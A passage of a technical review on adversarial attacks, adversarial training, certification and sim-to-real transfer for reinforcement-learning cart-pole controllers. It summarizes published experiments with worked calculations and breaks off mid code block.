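Four choices define an attack: what the attacker alters, what the attacker knows, how large each change may be, and how many changes are allowed.

An observation attack falsifies the readings and leaves the cart and pole untouched. An action attack replaces or alters the controller's push on the cart. An attacker can also change the physics or the starting state. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work published between 2021 and 2025 and finds that most attacks target what it calls the state space, which covers both the readings and the environment. Fewer attacks target actions or rewards.

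Falsifying a controller's readings requires access to it while it runs. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, consider an attacker without such access, who rearranges the objects in a simulated kitchen only before the episode starts. A similar cart-pole attacker would choose the pole or the starting tilt, much like the imagined opponent that picks the worst pole during robust training.

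Unlike a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker can't read the network's weights. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a black-box attack on simulated cars and drones. In 12 of 15 tests, the attack did more harm than every random attack with the same access. This comparison is useful because it separates the harm caused by well-chosen changes to the observations from the harm that any change of that size would cause.

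The limit on an attack's size depends on the target. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a bounded number to the chosen action, which suits a motor with adjustable force. Gym's cart has only two possible pushes, so an attacker can only reverse a push or leave it alone, and the natural limit is on how many pushes are reversed.

A limit can also cover the size and number of changes together. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested cart-pole policies against attackers with one budget for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the changes must stay within that budget. With a budget of 1, an attacker could alter all 200 observations by about 0.07 each or five of them by about 0.45 each. The attacks in the experiment began using the budget at the first step instead of saving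 it for the most damaging moments, so an attacker that waited might have done more harm.

### A formal model of false readings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the standard model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one element to an ordinary decision process, a set *B*(*s*) of false observations that the attacker may show when the true state is *s*. The policy chooses its push from the false observation *ŝ*, but the next state follows from the true one. For cart-pole, where nothing is random after the start, the worst return that an attacker can force on a fixed policy *π* satisfies

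```
V(s) =    min     [ r + γ V( next state from s after push π(ŝ) ) ]
       ŝ in B(s)
```

The robust objective for changed physics also contains a minimum, but in that objective the attacker changes how the cart and pole move, and the policy receives accurate observations of the result.

To an attacker, a fixed policy is part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train the attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers this way in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, without using the policy's weights. On two simulated walking robots, the learned attacker made the robot move backwards, while an earlier strong attack had made it stop.

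The controller's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no policy that does best from every state against the strongest attacker, at least among policies that use only the current observation. In their three-state example, the attacker reduces the best ordinary policy's reward to zero but can't affect a policy that acts at random. A cart-pole policy that pushes at random would also be unaffected, but it usually drops the pole within 30 steps.

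### A gradient attack on four readings

A white-box attacker can find a damaging false observation by calculating how sensitive the policy is to each reading. Let *L* be a score that rises as the policy leans towards the wrong push. The fast gradient sign method moves every reading by its full allowance in the direction that raises *L*:

```
false reading i = true reading i + εᵢ × sign( ∂L / ∂(reading i) )
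```

For example, suppose the linear policy weights the cart's position by 0.2, its velocity by 0.4, the pole's angle by 4 and its angular velocity by 1, and pushes right when the weighted sum is positive. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is still and leaning 0.02 radians to the right, the sum is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so the policy correctly pushes right. To reverse the push, the attacker lowers all four readings. If each may change by *ε*, the sum falls by *ε* × (0.2 + 0.4 + 4 + 1) = 5.6*ε*, so any *ε* above 0.0143 is enough. This method finds the worst possible change exactly for a linear policy but only approximates it for a neural network, because the network's sensitivities change as the readings move.

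The four readings have different units, so the same *ε* allows a different size of error in each. With *ε* at 0.075, the attacker can misreport the cart's position by 7.5 centimetres, or 3 per cent of the distance from the centre to the failure limit. The attacker can misreport the angle by 4.3 degrees, or 36 per cent of the distance to its limit. In the example, the angle accounts for 0.30 of the total shift of 0.42. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would make the position attack a hundred times weaker at the same *ε*, without altering the cart or the policy.

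*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) solves this by allowing a separate bound for each reading, but its cart-pole experiment used the same bound for all four. Zhang and colleagues instead applied a single bound to normalized readings in their 2020 experiments with simulated robots. One of their tasks, InvertedPendulum, is a cart-pole with adjustable force. With a bound of 0.3, the strongest attack cut a policy's return from 1,000 to 92. Because results varied so much between runs, they trained 11 policies with identical settings and reported the one with the median result under attack.

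An attacker can reverse a push most easily when the pole is nearly balanced, but a wrong push also does the least harm then. Suppose the linear policy above starts with the pole upright and at rest, and the attacker may change each reading by up to 0.075. After two wrong pushes, the weighted sum has reached −0.45 and the attacker can shift it by only 0.42, so the policy pushes in the correct direction despite the false readings. The attacker then has to wait for the pole to return towards balance, or work more slowly, for example by reporting a false lean that makes the cart drift towards the end of the track.

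### Why random noise does less harm

Random errors are a much weaker test than an attack with the same bounds. In the example, an attacker with *ε* = 0.075 can shift the weighted sum by 0.42 at every step, in whichever direction does the most harm. Uniform random noise within the same bounds typically shifts it by about 0.18, and half of the shifts favour the correct push.

The cart-pole results in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* fit this reasoning. A small DQN scored the maximum of 200 with true readings. A gradient attack of size 0.075 reduced its return to 105, while random noise of size 0.5, almost seven times as large, reduced it only to 145.

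The gap between attacks and random noise should widen with the number of readings, because an attacker can make all the errors push the controller's output in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel. If all readings matter equally, the attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of readings. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 results on a simulated humanoid with 376 readings are consistent with this. An ordinary PPO policy scored about 5,300 without interference and 5,600 under random noise, but 884 under the strongest attack with the same bound.

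Surviving one attack doesn't show that a policy would survive a stronger one. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, a separately trained PPO policy's return fell only from 4,620 to 4,589 under an attack that used the value estimates learned during training. It fell to 914 under Robust Sarsa, an attack that uses new value estimates learned from the finished policy's behavior. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still counts Robust Sarsa among its strongest tests. A policy's return under attack is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case return, which may be much lower.

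### An attacker that forces wrong pushes

An observation attack can succeed because a slight change to the input makes the network choose the wrong push, or because the policy recovers badly from that mistake. To study recovery alone, Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, assumed that the attacker always succeeds in making the policy choose the wrong push. They describe this as a perturbation of the state, but in effect it is an action attack.

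They trained one policy each with DQN, A2C and PPO2, a version of PPO, on the 500-step task. The attacker was also a DQN. At each step it received the state and the push the policy had chosen, and could either leave that push unchanged or substitute the one with the lower estimated value. Each substitution reduced the attacker's reward by one point. At the end of the episode, the attacker received 500 minus the policy's return, which is the adversarial regret for a policy that would otherwise have scored 500.

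Behzadan and Hsu ran the attack first without a tight limit on forced pushes, then with a limit of five. The table gives average results per episode.

| Policy | Regret, no tight limit | Forced pushes, no tight limit | Regret, limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 491.15 | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| A2C | 488.16 | 8.71 | 224 |
| PPO2 | 490.47 | 7.72 | 268.2 |

They concluded from both tests that A2C was the hardest policy to defeat and DQN the easiest.

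### How fast a pole can fall

The equations of motion cast doubt on the ranking obtained without a tight limit. The following calculation uses Gym's default values and is not from Behzadan and Hsu. If the pole starts upright and at rest and every push goes the same way, it leans 0.166 radians after eight steps and 0.215 after nine. The episode ends when the lean passes 0.2095 radians, so the return is 9 and the regret is 491. If the pole starts with the largest lean and tipping speed the starting rules allow, it falls in eight steps, for a regret of 492, which is the maximum regret Behzadan and Hsu report for all three policies.

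The number of forced pushes is also a poor measure of the policies. Because Gym updates the angle one step late, the last push before the fall has no effect, so eight wrong pushes are enough for the nine-step fall. If the attacker stops after six, the pole still falls on the eleventh step, even if the policy makes every remaining push correctly. Six forced pushes therefore give a regret of 489, seven give 490 and eight give 491. Subtracting one point per forced push leaves 483 in all three cases, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them.

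A2C's 8.71 forced pushes and slightly lower regret probably reflect an attacker that had learned less well, since eight wrong pushes in a row would have beaten A2C as quickly as the other two policies. The test without a tight limit therefore mostly measured the physics. If the push were reduced to 2 newtons, constant wrong pushes would take about 19 steps to drop the pole, and every policy would look more than twice as resilient.

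The physics also explains the attacker's timing. Behzadan and Hsu found that the attacker forced most of its pushes in the first few steps, and took this as evidence against an earlier assumption that attacks work best late in an episode. But the return counts steps survived, so an attacker that waits until step 300 has already let the controller earn 300 points.

### Why a limit of five separates the policies

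Five wrong pushes in a row, starting from rest, are not quite enough to guarantee a fall. If the policy then pushes correctly at every step, the pole leans to about 9 degrees and comes back, so whether it falls depends on the policy.

An upright pole that is already tipping outwards at 0.2 radians per second can't be saved after five more wrong pushes, and a single push changes the tilting speed by more than that, 0.29 radians per second. A policy that alternates its pushes perfectly keeps the speed within about 0.15, but if a policy lets the pole rock more widely, an attacker can wait until it is tipping fast enough. The result of the five-push test therefore depends on both how steadily a policy balances before the attack and how well it recovers afterwards.

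In roughly a quarter of permitted starting positions, the pole leans so far that five immediate wrong pushes make a fall certain. No policy could bring its regret close to zero against an attacker that always exploited these starts.

### How far to trust the ranking

The five-push regrets of 462.5, 224 and 268.2 are far enough apart to suggest a real difference between DQN and the other two policies. But this ranking of the policies may not hold for the algorithms that trained them, for several reasons.

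Behzadan and Hsu tested one policy per algorithm and gave no margins of error. They trained DQN for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO2 for a million, so DQN may have done worst because it had the least training. Two papers that share a method suggest how much single policies can vary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a small cart-pole DQN's score fell from 199 to 141 under random noise of size 0.25. The second paper, from 2020, used a network of the same size and reported about the same drop under noise twice as large.

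The attacker may also have had an easier job against DQN. It could only substitute the push that the target's value estimates rated lower. DQN chooses its pushes from those estimates, so with two actions the substitute was always the opposite push. A2C and PPO2 choose pushes with a policy that is separate from their value estimates. When the two disagreed, the substitute could be the push the policy had already chosen, and the attack had no effect. Inaccurate value estimates could therefore have made A2C and PPO2 look more robust.

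It is unclear whether the simulator enforced the five-push limit. Under the published reward rule, an attacker loses five points instead of one for a push beyond the fifth. If the simulator still carried out such pushes, an attacker would gain by using a sixth, since dropping the pole early earns it hundreds of points. Behzadan and Hsu took the five-push figures from the attackers' training curves and did not report testing the attackers separately after training.

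The average also doesn't show how the policies failed. A regret of 224 could mean that the pole fell almost at once in 46 per cent of episodes and stayed up in the rest, or that every episode ended around step 276. The full list of returns would show which happened.

### Newer benchmarks

Attack research has since moved towards shared tools. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released a library that combines attacks, defences and scoring rules for Gymnasium environments. Their published benchmark covers 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence. It uses a highway driving task and LunarLander, in which a controller lands a small spacecraft, but doesn't include cart-pole.

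Mohan and colleagues scored each policy over a range of attack sizes up to 0.05 and divided the result by that policy's score without an attack, so 1 means no loss. The table gives the LunarLander results without defences. The second column shows each policy's best average reward in training.

| Policy | Training reward | One gradient step | Ten smaller steps | Two readings at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
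| DQN | 273.4 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| PPO | 122.5 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| SAC | 286.0 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

PPO appears to improve under attack. Mohan and colleagues warn against calling this robustness, because the policy had learned the task poorly and small disturbances sometimes helped it. The attacks barely affected any of the three algorithms on the highway task, where scores were between 0.97 and 1.00.

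The ranking of the other two policies on LunarLander depends on the attack. A single gradient step harms DQN more, and ten smaller steps harm SAC more. Ten steps should normally produce a more damaging observation than one, so DQN's better score against them is surprising. This may be because each small step covers only a tenth of the allowed distance, so the attack stops short of the limit if the gradient changes direction along the way, while a single step always covers the full distance.

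## Can training or proof protect a controller, and does the protection carry over?

Training against an attacker usually makes a controller harder to fool, at least with attacks like those it trained on. There is much less evidence that it helps a cart-pole controller cope with a longer pole or a heavier cart. The most direct experiment dates from 2017, and its cart-pole results appear only as colour maps. Proofs can rule out some failures completely, but the property they prove is often narrower than surviving the episode.

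### Training on false readings

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training loop. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used the following version on cart-pole:

```
train a policy normally
repeat for many episodes:
    at each step:
        the attacker turns the true reading into a false one
        the policy chooses its push from the false reading
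        the simulator applies that push to the true state
        the learning algorithm updates the policy
```

The attacker can read the network's weights. It finds the direction in which a false reading makes the worst action more likely, tries many distances along that direction, and keeps the reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. Pattanaik and colleagues argue that this attack is better than an earlier one that only makes the best action less likely. Cart-pole has only two actions, so making the best one less likely also makes the worst one more likely. Their attack still did more damage there, probably because it tried many distances.

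Researchers trained a small Double DQN network for 50,000 steps, then retrained it under attack for another 50,000. They compared it with an ordinary policy that had the same total amount of training, so extra practice can't explain any difference. Both policies were trained with the default physics, then tested on a grid of cart masses and pole lengths, with 100 episodes per setting and four seeds. The researchers reported that adversarial training significantly improved return.

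The colour maps give some reason for caution. On the scale of the main comparison, the ordinary policy's return looks the same for every cart and pole, so Pattanaik and colleagues added an enlarged version in an appendix. The two policies' returns apparently differed much more than the ordinary policy's return varied with the physics. This could happen if the ordinary policy had not mastered the default task and retraining simply taught it to balance better. Packer and colleagues' ordinary A2C policies succeeded in at least 82 per cent of episodes with extreme physics, which would have left much less room for improvement.

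The same study's results on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, are easier to interpret. The gains came mostly in settings where the engine was only just strong enough. Neither policy could succeed with a weaker engine, and both succeeded with a stronger one. The cart-pole equivalent would be a variant with a narrow recoverable region, such as a 5-kilogram cart, and not a change in the pole's length, which doesn't narrow the region.

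### Why it might help with a different pole

The best argument that training against attacks also protects against changed physics is that both put the controller in unfamiliar states. A false reading causes a wrong push, which tips the pole to an angle and speed that ordinary training rarely reaches. A policy that learns to recover from such states may also recover when a different pole leads to them. EPOpt produces bad episodes by sampling different physical values, while Pattanaik and colleagues present their method as a way to produce them directly, without that sampling. They leave the theoretical link between attacks and changed physics to future work.

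If this argument is right, the false readings matter mainly because of the mistakes they cause. Replacing some pushes at random might then work just as well, but the experiment did not test this. The published procedure also doesn't specify whether the algorithm learns from the true reading or the false one. Either would teach the network to recover from mistakes. Learning from the false reading would also teach it to choose the same push for similar readings, which helps against attacks but has no obvious use with a longer pole.

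Lee and colleagues provide a more formal link, although their attacker disturbs the motion itself, not the readings. In a linear system, the next state is *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the state, *u* is the push, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe the physics. They show that without random noise, the worst disturbance is a fixed multiple of that same expression. The attacked system therefore behaves like an unattacked one with different physics:

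```
next x = A x + B u + disturbance = (K A) x + (K B) u
K = I + (γ² I − P)⁻¹ P
```

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *P* measures the future penalty from being in each state, and *γ* sets how heavily the attacker is penalized for large disturbances (it is not the discount factor). With a single state variable, *K* is *γ*²/(*γ*² − *P*), which is greater than 1, so the attacker amplifies both the system's own movement and the effect of the push. Shortening the pole also increases both, but by different factors. Preparing for this attacker differs from preparing for a weak motor, because a weaker push has less effect but doesn't change the system's own movement.

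Resistance to false readings can't help when the pole is outside the recoverable region, because even the correct push is then too weak. It also can't help if the simulator reverses the pushes, because even a policy that always interprets its readings correctly would quickly drop the pole when each push it chose moved the cart the wrong way.

### An attacker that controls friction

Carrying over is less of a problem if the attacker changes the physics during training. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained two small networks, an attacker and a defender, against each other on a cart-pole with adjustable force. The attacker sets the friction between cart and track and moves a target that the cart has to follow. The defender chooses the force using the target's position and the four usual readings,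 but it doesn't receive the friction.

The score measures safety margins instead of counting steps, so unlike Gym's reward, it distinguishes a pole that leans 1 degree from one that leans 11. At each step, it combines the smallest margin by which the pole's angle stays within its limits over a short window, weighted at 60 per cent, with the same measure for the cart's distance from the target, weighted at 40 per cent. Training updates the defender to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, using gradients calculated through the equations of motion. The defender gets two updates for each of the attacker's. Bortolussi and colleagues adjusted this balance by hand so that the attacker was challenging but did not stop the defender from learning.

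Bortolussi and colleagues tested the defender from 1,000 random starting states, with the trained attacker controlling the friction and target for ten seconds. The defender stayed within both limits every time. A sliding-mode controller, a classical design that switches its force to hold the system on a chosen line, performed worse overall and left the limits in a few cases. They note that their control rate of 20 decisions per second may have put the sliding-mode controller at a disadvantage. The defender's force also switched rapidly back and forth, which they suggest discouraging during training.

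This is evidence of protection against an attacker the defender had already practised against. It is a weak guide to other changes, because the masses and the pole's length stayed fixed. The friction was also fairly mild, with a maximum drag of 1 newton when the cart moves at 1 metre per second. The target could move at up to 5 metres per second, so following it may have been harder than coping with the friction, but the results do not separate the two effects.

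### The cost in ordinary performance

Adversarial training can make a controller perform worse when nobody attacks it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, using four simulated walking and running robots and PPO as the underlying algorithm. The table gives the average return without an attack, followed by the lowest average return under six kinds of observation attack. Each figure comes from the median of 17 trained policies.

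| Robot | Ordinary training | Training against the strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduced the ordinary return by 32 to 72 per cent. BARPO, Li and colleagues' own method, recovered most or all of the loss and also did better under attack. Its attacker chooses the false reading that most changes the policy's choice of action, rather than the one that most reduces the return. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training.

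Li and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the search for a policy, not from a conflict between the two goals. If false readings never change which action is best, a single policy can be optimal both with and without attacks. Training often fails to find that policy because the strongest attacker lowers the reward along most paths to it. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

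The drop in ordinary return also depends on the task. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained the same kinds of robot with Soft Actor-Critic. On HalfCheetah, one version of their method reduced the ordinary return from 10,985 to 6,027 while raising the worst return under attack from −51 to 4,647. On Walker2d, it raised the worst return from 337 to 3,442, and the ordinary return stayed at about 5,900.

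On cart-pole, the loss in return could be close to zero, as with worst-case training over different poles. A cart-pole policy earns nothing extra for taking risks, but the four robots earn points for moving forward quickly, so a slower, safer gait lowers their return.

### Limiting the attacker during training

A policy can't learn against an attacker that is too strong. If every early push is wrong, the pole falls in eight or nine steps whatever the policy does. Nakanishi and colleagues found a similar problem on Ant, where one version of their method failed when trained only on attacked episodes. An equal mix of attacked and ordinary data generally worked well.

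Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack's strength at every state. Let *Q* be the best return still achievable after taking a given action in a given state. The attack must satisfy

```
Q(attacked) ≥ Q(worst case) + a × [ Q(no attack) − Q(worst case) ]
```

where *a*, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that must remain achievable. On cart-pole, suppose an unattacked policy can last 500 steps and the worst attack ends the episode after 9. With *a* at 0.6, the attacker must leave the policy a way to last about 304 steps. It could falsify the readings heavily while the pole is nearly upright, but it would have to hold back when one more wrong push would make a fall certain.

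The exact rule requires knowing the best possible response to each attack, so Schott and colleagues estimate it with neural networks. They tested the method on HalfCheetah with three seeds. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength resisted mainly that strength. Training on randomly chosen strengths gave broader protection, and the adaptive method with *a* at 0.6 scored higher still, both with and without attacks. They attacked only observations and left attacks on the dynamics to future work. If protection does not carry over well from one attack strength to another, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to a different pole.

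### Certificates for a single push

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. The simplest kind concerns a single decision. For a linear policy it follows from a formula that Pattanaik and colleagues use to explain gradient attacks. If each reading can change by at most *ε*, the weighted sum can change by at most *ε* times the total size of the weights. The push therefore stays the same if

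```
| w₁ x + w₂ v + w₃ θ + w₄ ω |  >  ε ( |w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + |w₄| )
```

For the linear policy and starting position in the previous section's example, the limit is 0.08/5.6 = 0.0143. The gradient attack succeeds just above that value, and the certificate rules out any successful attack below it.

This bound does not depend on the physics, so it holds for any cart and pole but does not show that the push is the right one. Keeping only the weight on the angle raises the certified limit in this example from 0.0143 to 0.02, but the resulting policy lasts about 42 steps even when all its readings are accurate.

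For a neural network, a program can start with the range of possible readings and calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, layer by layer. If one push scores higher than the other throughout the final ranges, the program certifies the decision. The ranges are often too wide because the simplest version treats the units as independent. Suppose one unit outputs *θ* and another outputs −*θ*. Their sum is always zero, but when the true angle is zero, adding their ranges separately gives a range of −2*ε* to 2*ε*. The method can therefore fail to certify a push that no attack could change.

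*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and its 2020 successor use such ranges while the controller is running. The controller chooses the push whose lowest possible value is highest, rather than the push with the highest estimated value. The guarantee applies to the network's estimates. Estimates learned on a one-metre pole may be wrong for a two-metre pole, and the range calculation would not detect the error.

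Policy smoothing, a method by Kumar, Levine and Feizi, gives a guarantee about the score. The controller deliberately adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every reading. Suppose the noisy policy lasts at least 450 steps with probability *p* when nobody attacks it. If the attacker has a budget *B* for the whole episode (again the square root of the sum of the squared changes), then

```
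probability of lasting 450 steps under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 0.99 and *B* equals *σ*, the guaranteed probability is about 0.91. The limit is stricter than it may look. With *B* at 0.05, an attacker who spreads the changes evenly over 500 steps can alter one reading by only about 0.002 at each step.

The formula works for any physics, but *p* has to come from trials on the cart and pole that will be attacked. A new pole therefore requires new trials, though these don't need an attacker.

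### A proof for the whole episode

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a property holds in every possible run, such as that the pole never leans past 12 degrees. A simplified cart-pole is small enough to check by hand. For example, a policy might use only the angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*, and push right when *y* = 4*θ* + *ω* is positive. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.01, the calculated *y* can be wrong by up to 0.05, so the policy can push the wrong way only when the true *y* is between −0.05 and 0.05.

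With the default physics and the linear formula for the pole's acceleration, each step multiplies *y* by about 1.08, and the push then adds or subtracts 0.29. After a wrong push, the size of *y* is at most 1.08 × 0.05 + 0.29, or about 0.35. A correct push keeps *y* within that range, and every permitted start has a *y* of at most 0.25, so the size of *y* never exceeds 0.35.

The angle follows from *y*, because one Euler step gives

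```
new θ = θ + 0.02 ω = 0.92 θ + 0.02 y
```

As long as *y* stays below 0.35, the pole can't lean more than 0.35/4 = 0.087 radians, or 5 degrees. No sequence of false readings within the limit can tip it further.

The same argument works for changed physics with one extra term. Let *p* now stand for the effect of one push on *ω*, and let *Y* be the largest possible size of *y*:

```
Y = (5.4 ε + p) / (1 − 0.005 |λ² − 16| )        largest lean = Y/4
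```

*Y* cannot be less than 0.25 because of the starting positions. The table gives an upper bound on the pole's lean for two sizes of false reading. "No proof" means the bound exceeds 12 degrees, not that the pole would fall.

| Change | *ε* = 0.01 | *ε* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0° | 8.1° |
| Half-length 1.0 m | 3.6° | 6.2° |
| Half-length 0.25 m | 9.9° | no proof |
| Half-length 0.125 m | no proof | no proof |
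| Push 2 N | 3.6° | 4.7° |

The protection carries over to longer poles, somewhat shorter poles and weaker pushes. Short poles are harder to certify because each push turns them further. A weaker push gives a tighter bound because a wrong push does less harm. A push of 2 newtons is still enough to bring the pole back from any of these angles.

The proof covers the pole but not the cart, and an attacker can exploit this. By reporting both readings 0.01 too low, the attacker makes the policy hold the pole at a steady lean of 0.0125 radians to the right. This requires the cart to accelerate at about 0.12 metres per second squared, which takes it off the track in six to seven seconds. The episode ends well before step 500, with the pole still almost upright. With *ε* at 0.05, the cart leaves the track in about three seconds.

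Adding weights on the cart's position and velocity can counteract the drift, but the proof then has to cover four state variables instead of two. A proof for a neural network also has to bound the network's output over every region of states that the cart and pole might reach. The hand calculation assumes that readings arrive without delay, the push reaches full strength immediately and there is no friction. If any of these assumptions is false, the bounds in the table no longer hold.

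## What happens when the controller runs on a real cart and pole?

Real carts have delays, slow motors and friction, which that hand calculation left out. Policies that learned to balance in simulation have worked on real carts when the simulator was accurate enough. Swing-up, in which the controller must first raise the pole from hanging down, is much harder to transfer. Xu and Tran (2026) compared seven swing-up policies in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. Six of them raised the pole in all 100 undisturbed simulated episodes, but only one worked in the laboratory. Researchers call this difference between simulation and hardware the sim-to-real gap.

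### What Gym leaves out

In Gym, a push is 10 newtons at any cart speed. A real motor pushes less as it speeds up, because turning it generates a voltage that opposes the supply. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, list the properties of a laboratory cart whose motor runs on up to 10 volts. By their figures, full voltage pushes the stationary cart with about 17 newtons. At 1 metre per second, the opposing voltage reduces this by 7.7 newtons and mechanical drag by another 5.4, leaving about 4.

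In the master's thesis *Simulation meets Real-World*, Bantel (2023) pushed an unpowered Quanser cart by hand and recorded how it slowed down. The braking force was roughly constant, so friction does not always grow with speed. The cart also accelerated differently to the left and to the right, and at the lowest motor settings it did not move, probably because the motor could not overcome static friction.

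Delay depends heavily on the equipment. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a cart built from standard industrial parts. Its control computer, its motor controller and the device between them each ran on their own clock. A command took about 100 milliseconds to show up in the sensor readings, and some of its effects appeared later. Riedmiller's 2005 cart-pole kept the whole loop under 50 milliseconds, but only because its builders had designed it for that purpose.

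Sensors also add small errors. The encoder on Bantel's cart divides a full turn into 4,096 steps, so it measures the pole's angle to within 0.09 degrees. A controller that works out the pole's speed from two readings 0.02 seconds apart can therefore only distinguish speeds in steps of 0.077 radians per second, about a quarter of the change in pole speed that one push makes in Gym.

Real carts also have less room than simulated ones, and they can break. Xu and Tran trained their balancing policies to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, a twelfth of the distance Gym allows. Wheels can slip when the cart reverses suddenly, and friction changes as the gears wear.

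### Balancing with a rough and an accurate model

Xu and Tran (2025) tested how accurate a simulator has to be by training two balancing policies on different models of their cart. Both policies used the same basic policy gradient method and the same small network. The detailed model included friction and the motor's rotating parts. The simplified one left these out, treated the pole's mass as concentrated at one point, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation.

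The simplifications were substantial. Without friction, the calculated growth rate of the fall is 6.1 per second for the simplified pole and about 5.1 per second for the detailed one. Each volt also turns the simplified pole about 60 per cent more strongly.

Both policies balanced the pole in simulation. Xu and Tran then ran each one five times in the laboratory. The policy from the simplified model dropped the pole within 5 seconds in one run and drove the cart off the track after about 4 seconds in another. In a third, it balanced the pole for almost 30 seconds while the cart swung further and further from the centre, until it left the track. In the other two runs, the pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. Nobody touched the pole in any of these runs. Three of the five would have earned a full score in CartPole-v1, which requires balancing for ten seconds.

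The policy from the detailed model kept the pole up in all five of its runs, even when the researchers tapped it to about 14 degrees from vertical. Training episodes had ended at 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, so the policy recovered from larger tilts than training had allowed. It recovered more slowly from taps in one direction than in the other, although the equations are symmetric. In their 2026 paper, the researchers report the same result and stress that the policy needed neither domain randomization nor further training on the cart. During training, the policy had drawn its voltages at random around a preferred value, which may have given it some practice with disturbances.

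The terms missing from the other policy's model can't explain its failure on their own, because that policy also balanced the pole in a simulation of the detailed model, where the cart strayed only a little past the 0.2-metre limit. Something that neither model included, or a wrong value in the detailed model, must have contributed.

Xu and Tran suspect that the cause is the cart's damping, the drag that grows with its speed. They calculated how strongly each of twelve physical values affects the controlled system. Damping ranked fifth for the policy trained on the simplified model and ninth for the other policy, and its value is uncertain because it comes from an experimental estimate. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding only damping to the simplified model and retraining.

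They also compared the policies' regions of attraction in the detailed simulation, using the same 80,979 starting states for both. The policy from the detailed model recovered from 57 per cent of them and the other policy from 20 per cent. Most of these states were close to ones already shown to be recoverable, so the gap between the policies is more informative than either percentage.

### Balancing with Gym's own simulator

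Bantel got better results with a simple model. He started from Gym's cart-pole, set the masses, pole length, track length and push force to match the real cart, and added a third action that applies no force. The simulator still had no friction. DQN policies trained in it could balance the real pole, but not reliably.

Two of the policies had similar scores in simulation, where the ceiling effect hid the difference between them. On the real cart, one scored about 480 out of 500 by a measure that deducts points for tilt and distance from the centre. The other let the cart drift to one side until it had to turn back, and then dropped the pole. Bantel thinks friction stopped this second policy from tipping the pole back across the vertical.

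Finer control made the policies more dependent on the motor model. Bantel gave them nine force levels, from −4 to 4 newtons, and matched each level to a motor setting by eye. When he spaced the settings evenly instead, the same policies did much worse, and some dropped the pole. When every push is at full strength, a policy mainly has to choose the right direction, but with graded pushes, balancing also depends on the motor delivering the chosen force.

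Bantel then measured the motor's force at each setting and tried several friction models. For ten policies from each version of the simulator, he divided the score on the real cart by the score in simulation. A constant friction force gave a much closer match than one proportional to speed, and adding friction at the hinge improved the match further. Xu and Tran's detailed model used friction proportional to speed and still produced a good balancing policy, so the best model may depend on the cart. The ratio is also a flawed measure, because a policy that does equally badly in both places scores a perfect 1.

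### The policy that broke a wheel

After succeeding at balancing, Xu and Tran trained a swing-up policy on the detailed model with TD3, an actor–critic method for continuous actions. The policy worked in simulation, but in the laboratory it changed the motor voltage so abruptly that the cart slipped and a plastic wheel broke, and the researchers stopped the run after about 2 seconds. At one point the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The pole had been swinging up as intended until then.

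A simulation could have shown the problem in advance. When Xu and Tran later added random noise to the simulated readings and voltages, the policy switched just as violently. Training had not discouraged this switching, since a simulated wheel can't slip or break. CartPole-v1 even requires it, because the only actions are two full-strength pushes.

Their remedy was a low-pass filter, which smooths the policy's commands:

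```
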